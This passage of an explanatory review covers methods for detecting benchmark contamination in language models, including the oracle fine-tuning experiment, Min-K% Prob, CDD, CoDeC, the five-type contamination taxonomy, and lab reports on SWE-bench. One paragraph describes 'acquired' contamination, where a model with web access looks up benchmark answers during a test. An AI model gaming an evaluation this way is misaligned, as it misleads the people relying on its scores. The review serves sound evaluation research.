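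On HumanEval the completion method found four near matches before the fine-tuning and none after it. The original rule requires only two near matches to flag a benchmark, so the method flagged HumanEval before the researchers planted a quarter of it and cleared it afterwards. The p-values were no better, rising on five of the six planted splits and falling on two of the three untouched ones. As with GPT-4 on DROP, a sample of ten HumanEval items would contain few planted ones. The fine-tuning may also have taught the model to respond to benchmark text with reasoning, which would make it less likely to continue the text word for word, but nobody has tested this.

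The order test gave p = 0.00 for BIG-Bench Hard before fine-tuning, which is normally a strong sign of contamination, and p = 0.10 after Llama 2 had trained on the whole benchmark. This increase is hard to explain. Three more passes through the file should not have weakened the effect, whether the model had already memorized the file's order or the examples simply aren't exchangeable. But the test used only ten shards, so its p-values are unstable.

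The test's one apparent success was the DROP training split, where p fell from 0.07 to 0.01. Across nine splits, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in twelve. The misses are less surprising, because Oren and colleagues had put the limit of reliable detection at around four verbatim copies, and the oracle model was trained on altered items, each repeated three times.

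### Min-K% Prob and the missing minus sign

All nine Min-K% values fell after fine-tuning. Samuel and colleagues call this surprising, since the questions had stayed the same and the model should have found them more familiar. They evidently take a lower value to mean that the model finds the text less familiar.

The researchers probably dropped the minus sign from their log-probabilities. If so, the fall is in the expected direction, and MMLU's change from 7.40 to 5.46 is a rise from −7.40 to −5.46. This is an inference, because the researchers do not discuss the sign, but the values cannot be plain probabilities, which never exceed 1.

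If this reading is right and the logarithms are natural, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the least expected fifth of the tokens in an MMLU item rose about sevenfold (e^1.94), from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 240. The next table gives the fall for each split.

| Split | Planted | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 8.40 | 4.47 | 3.93 |
| MMLU test | 100% | 7.40 | 5.46 | 1.94 |
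| ARC-Challenge train | 50% | 7.72 | 5.94 | 1.78 |
| DROP train | 50% | 6.04 | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K train | 25% | 7.87 | 6.12 | 1.75 |
| HumanEval test | 25% | 6.88 | 5.16 | 1.72 |
| ARC-Challenge test | 0% | 7.72 | 5.99 | 1.73 |
| GSM8K test | 0% | 7.88 | 6.23 | 1.65 |
| DROP test | 0% | 5.50 | 4.07 | 1.43 |

Samuel and colleagues write that no detector showed a consistent trend with the planted percentage. This is not quite right for Min-K%, whose average fall is 1.60 for the untouched splits, 1.74 at 25%, 1.77 at 50% and 2.94 at 100%. The rank correlation between the planted percentage and the fall is 0.93, and fewer than one in a thousand random orderings of the nine falls would match the percentages this closely. The falls come from a single fine-tuning run and different kinds of text, so this isn't proof, but it is the only sign in the experiment that a detector responded to the amount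 planted.

The fall would be of little use to someone trying to detect contamination. It was almost as large on the untouched test splits as on the partly planted training splits, so most of it has nothing to do with exposure to particular items. Training on GSM8K problems presumably makes all GSM8K problems more predictable. Samuel and colleagues had warned that methods based on probabilities might raise false alarms in this way, and if the minus sign is missing, their own results support that warning.

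The three benchmarks with both splits show roughly how weak the remaining signal is. The training split fell further than the test split by 0.05 for ARC-Challenge, 0.33 for DROP and 0.10 for GSM8K. Only some of the training items were planted, so dividing by the planted share gives the extra fall per planted item, which is about 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4. The values of individual items within these training splits have a standard deviation of about 1, so those of planted and unplanted items would overlap heavily.

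An outsider would also have only the "after" column, because they would lack the model from before the contamination. The lowest value in that column, which indicates the most familiar text, belongs to the DROP test split, which was not used in the fine-tuning.

### Limits of the experiment

The oracle is one model from one training run, and each benchmark had only one level of contamination, so readers cannot compare 25% with 50% contamination on the same text. The partly planted splits would have allowed a cleaner test because they contain seen and unseen items from the same source. Samuel and colleagues could have calculated an AUC for these items, but they report only averages for whole splits.

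The researchers also had no second model trained on the original answers, so it's impossible to tell whether the detectors missed the contamination because of the rewritten answers, the low learning rate, the small samples or some weakness that would also affect verbatim text. They acknowledge that they did not find the reasons for the failures. They had no model with the same items planted in pretraining either, so the experiment doesn't test their prediction that fine-tuning contamination is harder to detect.

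Samuel, Zhou and Zou also do not report whether the fine-tuning raised the model's benchmark scores. It may not have, because it consisted of three passes at a low learning rate, with solutions that Llama 2 had written itself and that may often have been wrong. If the scores did not rise, the detectors missed contamination that did no harm.

### Later experiments with fine-tuning and continued pretraining

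Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD, a detector that needs only a model's text output. CDD has the model answer a question once using the most probable token at every step, then 50 more times with some randomness. The score is the share of these 50 answers that differ from the first by at most five token edits within the first 100 tokens. A model that has memorised an answer should repeat it with little variation.

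Sela fine-tuned small open models of 70 to 410 million parameters on GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition problems, with the planted items appearing one, five or ten times in the data. Across 27 conditions with the largest model, CDD's accuracy exceeded 55% (guessing gives 50%) in only seven, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-K% Prob. CDD worked only when training had made the model's answers nearly identical to one another, and in the examples Sela inspected, those answers reproduced the training data.

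After full fine-tuning on GSM8K with a single copy of each planted item, CDD was 50% accurate and Min-K% Prob was 100% accurate. With ten copies, CDD reached 96%. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because Sela chose each method's cut-off to suit the test items, but that choice does not explain Min-K% Prob's perfect separation.

The single-copy result is relevant to the oracle result because Sela's model, like the oracle model, was trained on each planted item three times, once in each pass through the data. Min-K% Prob can evidently detect contamination from fine-tuning under some conditions. Sela's model was about 170 times smaller than the oracle model and was trained with a learning rate 25 times higher. Its training set had only 400 items, and the items kept their original answers. Any of these differences could explain the different outcome.

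Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, planted questions by continued pretraining. They used four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. For each model and benchmark they selected 600 questions that the model answered wrongly and found unusually unexpected, and trained it on 300 of them for ten epochs. They then compared the following methods:

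- The n-gram method has the model write out the answer options and checks whether they match the originals.
- The permutation method checks whether the model gives the published order of the options a higher probability than any other order. With four options there are 24 orders. A faster variant compares options two at a time.
- The semi-half method removes all but the last seven words of the question and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

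Hidayat and colleagues scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that had leaked with the share of leaked items that the method flagged. The n-gram method scored 82 to 88 on MMLU and 96 to 100 on HellaSwag. The semi-half method scored 51 to 71. Half the items had leaked, so flagging every item would give an F1 of 67, and the semi-half method mostly did no better. The permutation method was in between on most settings, at 78 to 96.

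The n-gram method resembles the completion method that failed on the oracle, since both depend on recitation. Training for ten epochs on unaltered text makes recitation much more likely than training for three epochs on rewritten answers. The n-gram method is known to give false alarms on MMLU's moral scenarios questions, because they all have the same options, such as "Not wrong, Wrong", and a model can reproduce these without having seen the particular question. Hidayat and colleagues also found that models still answered some leaked questions wrongly, which is another reason not to assume that the oracle's scores rose.

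### Reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning, many models now go through reinforcement learning, which rewards the solutions they write that reach the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on contaminated data weakened the signals that most detectors use.

Benchmark questions can also enter during reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, point out that pretraining and fine-tuning directly raise the probability of the training text, which is the signal Min-K% Prob and similar methods rely on. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results and has no fixed text to imitate, so there is less reason to expect this signal.

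They looked instead for a habit of solving a problem in one particular way. Their method, Self-Critique, first has the model solve the problem and records the entropy at each token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all possible next tokens v

Entropy is close to zero when one next token is almost certain, and higher when several are plausible. The method then shows the model its own solution, asks for a different one and records the entropies again. The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences (how closely their patterns match), multiplied by the ratio of the shorter solution's length to the longer's. If the similarity is 0.9 and the solutions have 400 and 500 tokens, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A high score means that the entropy sequence changed little despite the request for a different solution, which counts as a sign of contamination.

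Tao and colleagues planted problems in the data they used to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American maths competition, and from two sets of generated logic puzzles. The table gives the AUC for telling planted from unplanted problems, averaged over the four sets. The researchers applied the older detectors to the models' responses, because reinforcement learning mainly changes those.

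| Detector | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Recall (effect of an unrelated text placed in front) | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| CDD | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Most of the older detectors did little better than guessing. Tao and colleagues also tried three reinforcement learning algorithms on a smaller Qwen model with one of the puzzle sets, and there Self-Critique's AUC averaged only 0.60. The AIME results are uncertain because each edition has 30 problems, half of which were planted. Self-Critique's AUC of 0.72 on both editions with Qwen2.5 therefore has a margin of error of nearly 0.2.

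The method needs token probabilities, although those of the three most likely tokens at each step were almost enough. An AUC of 0.70 means that in three out of ten pairs of a planted and an unplanted problem, the unplanted one gets the higher score, so the method is too unreliable to show that a model trained on any particular question.

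## How far can a benchmark score be trusted when contamination cannot be ruled out?

Samuel and colleagues compared detectors from 2023 and 2024. Newer detectors are much better at one task, telling whether a whole dataset was part of a model's pretraining data.

### Detectors that add context

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe a detector called CoDeC. If a model has never seen a dataset, showing it one item usually helps it predict another, because the first item reveals the style and format. A model that has already learned the dataset gains little from the extra item, which may even disrupt a memorised sequence. CoDeC therefore measures the average log-probability of each item's tokens twice, alone and with another item from the same dataset in front of it:

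Δ(x) = log p(x | another item) − log p(x)

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If the extra item makes 70 of 100 items less probable, the score is 70%.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 open models with known training data. When comparing whole datasets instead of single items, CoDeC reached an AUC of 0.999 and Min-K% Prob reached 0.785.

CoDeC needs token probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for black-box access. The method asks the model for the next token at selected points in a text, with and without similar texts in front, and counts how often the added context corrects a wrong guess ("helped") or spoils a right one ("hurt"). The score is hurt / (helped + hurt). In a patent text from a small model's training data, context helped 2 guesses and hurt 11, for a score of 0.85. In a patent text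 from 2025, it helped 10 and hurt 1, for a score of 0.09. The result changes at only about one position in ten, so the method saves queries by testing 16 tokens per text, chosen from the words the text shares with the added context.

The table shows how well several methods separated seen from unseen datasets on 11 base models. The last column gives the share of seen datasets detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

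| Method | Access | AUC | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average log-probability | grey-box | 0.585 | 12% |
| Min-K% Prob | grey-box | 0.599 | 13% |
| Average adjusted for how well the text compresses | grey-box | 0.759 | 15% |
| CoDeC | grey-box | 0.961 | 70% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | black-box | 0.952 | 89% |

These results probably overstate how well the new methods work. The seen datasets were parts of the training corpora, such as patents, forum posts and code, while the unseen ones came from after the models' cutoff dates. The two groups therefore differ in date and often in subject, which is the same weakness as in WikiMIA. Lau and colleagues argue that a difference in subject would not explain why context makes predictions worse. But context can only worsen a prediction that was good without it, so predictable text can get a high score even if the model has never seen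 it. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on how well the model predicts the text without context. Min-K% Prob's AUC also fell from 0.785 to 0.599 between the two studies, which used many of the same models, so the results depend heavily on the choice of datasets.

### Post-training and commercial models

Lau and colleagues also checked whether post-training erases the traces of pretraining, and found that it mostly did not. After instruction fine-tuning or training on human preferences, the AUC stayed the same or rose slightly for four of the five models, and fell from 0.910 to 0.859 for OLMo 7B. In the oracle experiment, by contrast, the contamination itself entered during fine-tuning.

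Zawalski and colleagues tested that case. They fine-tuned four models on one dataset at a time, and CoDeC's score rose above 90% each time. However, after a model was fine-tuned on some MMLU questions, CoDeC also gave a high score to MMLU questions the model had not seen. CoDeC evidently responds to the kind of text as well as to particular items, so it can't distinguish a leaked test split from a training split that the developer was free to use. It would probably have flagged the oracle's three untouched test splits too. Zawalski and colleagues write that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data.

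Post-training did more harm to detectors that rely on a model's free-form answers. *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC of one such detector, VeilProbe, fell from 0.936 on a base model to 0.888 on its chat version. The paper's correction, CalibDCD, takes texts the model is known not to have seen and varies the prompt, for example by adding the word "Answer". It then reduces the influence of the features that make these texts look as if the model had seen them. This raised the AUC in all 24 combinations of detector, model and text collection, by an average of 2.1 percentage points. The gain is small, and the collections were books, scientific papers and Wikipedia pages rather than benchmark questions. The texts used for the correction also remained in the test pool, which may have improved the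 results slightly.

Lau and colleagues' audit of five models through commercial interfaces was much less successful. Their method requires starting the model's reply with the beginning of a text, which some providers no longer allow for newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 allowed this but usually responded as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the researchers expected to be in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 material on any of the five models. Since MMLU has been public for years, it is more likely that the method failed than that none of the models were trained on it. Lau and colleagues think that strong models already predict such text so well that context changes few of their predictions.

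### From exposure to an inflated score

A score may be contaminated even if a detector finds no leak. If half of all benchmarks had leaked into a model's pretraining data, a benchmark that Min-K% Prob did not flag would still have a 48% chance of having leaked, given the detection rates in the table above. For Lau and colleagues' method, the chance would be 10%, but only for models and datasets like those in their experiment.

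A positive result doesn't show how much the score is inflated. As a simple model, suppose that a model can solve a share a of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a share m, and that the two are unrelated. Its score is then

s = a + m(1 − a)

Memorising 20% of the answers would raise a score of 50% to 60%, but a score of 90% only to 92%. A reported score of 80% could reflect a true ability of 80% if the model has memorised none of the answers, 75% if it has memorised 20% of them, or 60% if it has memorised half. Detectors do not measure the share of answers memorised, because a model may have seen a question without being able to recall the answer.

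In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect of contamination grows with repetition. They trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test split in the training data. Up to ten copies barely changed the share of problems the models solved, but around 100 copies raised it sharply. The gain came entirely from memorisation, since scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

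Contamination changed the models' probabilities much earlier than their scores. With a single copy of the test split in the training data, almost all models predicted its text better than the researchers estimated an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power. That estimate extrapolates from very small models, but the result shows how a detector based on probabilities could correctly report exposure even when the score is not inflated.

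These numbers of copies do not carry over to large models. MATH's test split has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies would make up roughly 2% of the training text for the largest model tested and 20% for the smallest, but only a tiny fraction of a training set with trillions of tokens. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. Further training on fresh text reduced this benefit, and choosing each token more randomly cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

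In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect on larger models, using tasks whose answers cannot be worked out. Each task has a gap in a database query (SQL) or a short Python program, four options for filling it, and an arbitrary key that determines which option is correct. Without the leaked answer, a model can only guess and will be right 25% of the time. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small add-ons to the model), each on the answers to a different half of 1,024 tasks. The effect is the accuracy on a task with the adapter trained on its answer minus the accuracy with the other adapter, so each task serves as its own control.

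The table gives accuracies in per cent and gains in percentage points. The reworded version changed only the phrasing, while the restructured version also renamed tables, columns or data fields.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain, reworded | Gain, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
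| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All of these gains are statistically significant. They may have persisted under rewording because Singh's reworded tasks kept the key, so a model that had learned which answer belongs to a key could still use it. This need not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, since rewording a MATH problem changes the text that the small models had memorised. Whether real benchmarks behave more like Singh's tasks or the MATH problems probably depends on how much of the original wording a model needs to retrieve the answer.

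Subtracting Singh's average gain of 6.3 points from a suspicious score would be wrong. Models can solve real benchmark questions without having seen the answers, so a leaked answer often adds nothing. Singh's training was also unusually intensive, with each answer appearing 64 times. Even within the experiment, the gains differed by a factor of three, and Gemma gained more than Mistral on SQL but less on Python. Singh concludes that the effect depends on the combination of benchmark and model, and does not propose a universal correction.

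### Private, fresh and reworded tests

Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by using questions that the model is unlikely to have seen, most obviously by keeping the test private. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that a private test closes only one of five routes by which information about the answers can reach a model.

| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedy |
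|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in any form | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the question | Control the sources, or combine several in one question |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks the model to predict | Ask about events still open at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | The pattern of many similar questions | Change names and numbers, or generate new questions |
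| Acquired | The answer, found during the test itself | Isolate the test environment and review the transcripts |

For example, a private medical benchmark based on published case reports is exposed from the start if those reports are in the training data. Only the first type is data contamination in the usual sense. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that whether the others count depends on what the score is meant to measure. Knowing the medical literature is part of being a good doctor, so recalling a case report is a problem only if the test is meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar cases.

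The fifth type matters more as models learn to use tools. A model with web access can look up a benchmark even if the model's developers removed it from the training data. Private questions are safe only while the answers stay offline, and the benchmark's makers cannot guarantee in advance that every later test run will be free of contamination.

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, list drawbacks of the usual alternatives. Outsiders can't easily verify results on private tests. Regularly replacing the questions takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's. Rewording can change how difficult a question is, so a lower score on the new version may have nothing to do with memorisation.

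Samuel, Zhou and Zou propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. Benchmark makers would release, instead of the text, the internal values that a reference model calculates while processing each question, and evaluators would translate these values for the model they want to test. If the translation is imperfect, a model might fail because it received a garbled question, and the score would have a new source of error in place of contamination.

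### What laboratories check and disclose

Developers can search their own training data for benchmark questions, but string matching misses paraphrased or translated ones. Angulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrased test questions escaped such filters, and training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on those tests to GPT-4's level.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

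The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem, trying different ways to draw out memorized material. Each model reproduced the official solution or exact details of the problem description for some problems. This method is a more persistent version of token completion overlap, and the matches are good evidence of exposure, but not all of them show that a model had memorized a solution. In OpenAI's published example, Claude Opus 4.5 recited the code that the official fix removed, which a model taking the test is given anyway.

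The faulty tests provided some of the best evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Without this leaked knowledge, it would plausibly have failed. OpenAI does not say how many problems each model had seen or how many points this added to its score, so the published evidence does not fully support OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to its problems.

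OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew this recommendation in July 2026, a date given by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so scores can be too low or too high even without contamination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, still has a section on SWE-bench Pro but none on SWE-bench Verified.

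Anthropic tried to estimate the effect of memorisation in an earlier system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to two pages of notes by an outside reader, *Benchmark Contamination* and *Section 6*, a Claude model compared each SWE-bench solution with the official one and estimated the probability that it was memorised. When Anthropic excluded problems above a cut-off probability, pass rates stayed stable however strict the cut-off was, and Mythos Preview kept its lead. This check is most likely to catch copied code, and could miss a case like "edit_only", where a model has memorised one crucial name and generates the rest.

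Anthropic wrote new versions of the questions in CharXiv, a test about scientific charts. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the new versions, which suggests that memorising the original wording did not help much. The comparison assumes that both versions are equally hard, and it would not detect exposure that also helps with the new versions. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, another test with images, because many of its images were in the training data and it was hard to create equally difficult replacements.

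Such detailed reporting seems to be rare. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders apply a fixed manual to 41 documents, including system cards, benchmark papers and independent evaluations. Of the 38 documents in the final analysis, only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, and 21% at least mentioned the subject. None covered all five types of contamination. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document, so they may have missed better reporting elsewhere, especially in system cards that cover dozens of tests.

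The coders also often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement by weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight things they coded. Some of the low values are misleading. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of the documents, but kappa was 0.00 because almost no document mentioned it, which made chance agreement high. The coders did disagree about acquired contamination. They gave the same code in only 55% of cases and often disagreed about whether the category applied at all. The finding that disclosure is sparse is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages, which depend on how an author settled the disputed cases.

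Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a short form with each score. The evaluator would mark each of the five types as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable, and explain any "unknown". An outside evaluator of a commercial model would often have to enter "unknown" for the first three types, but can check the other two by testing altered questions and reading the transcripts.
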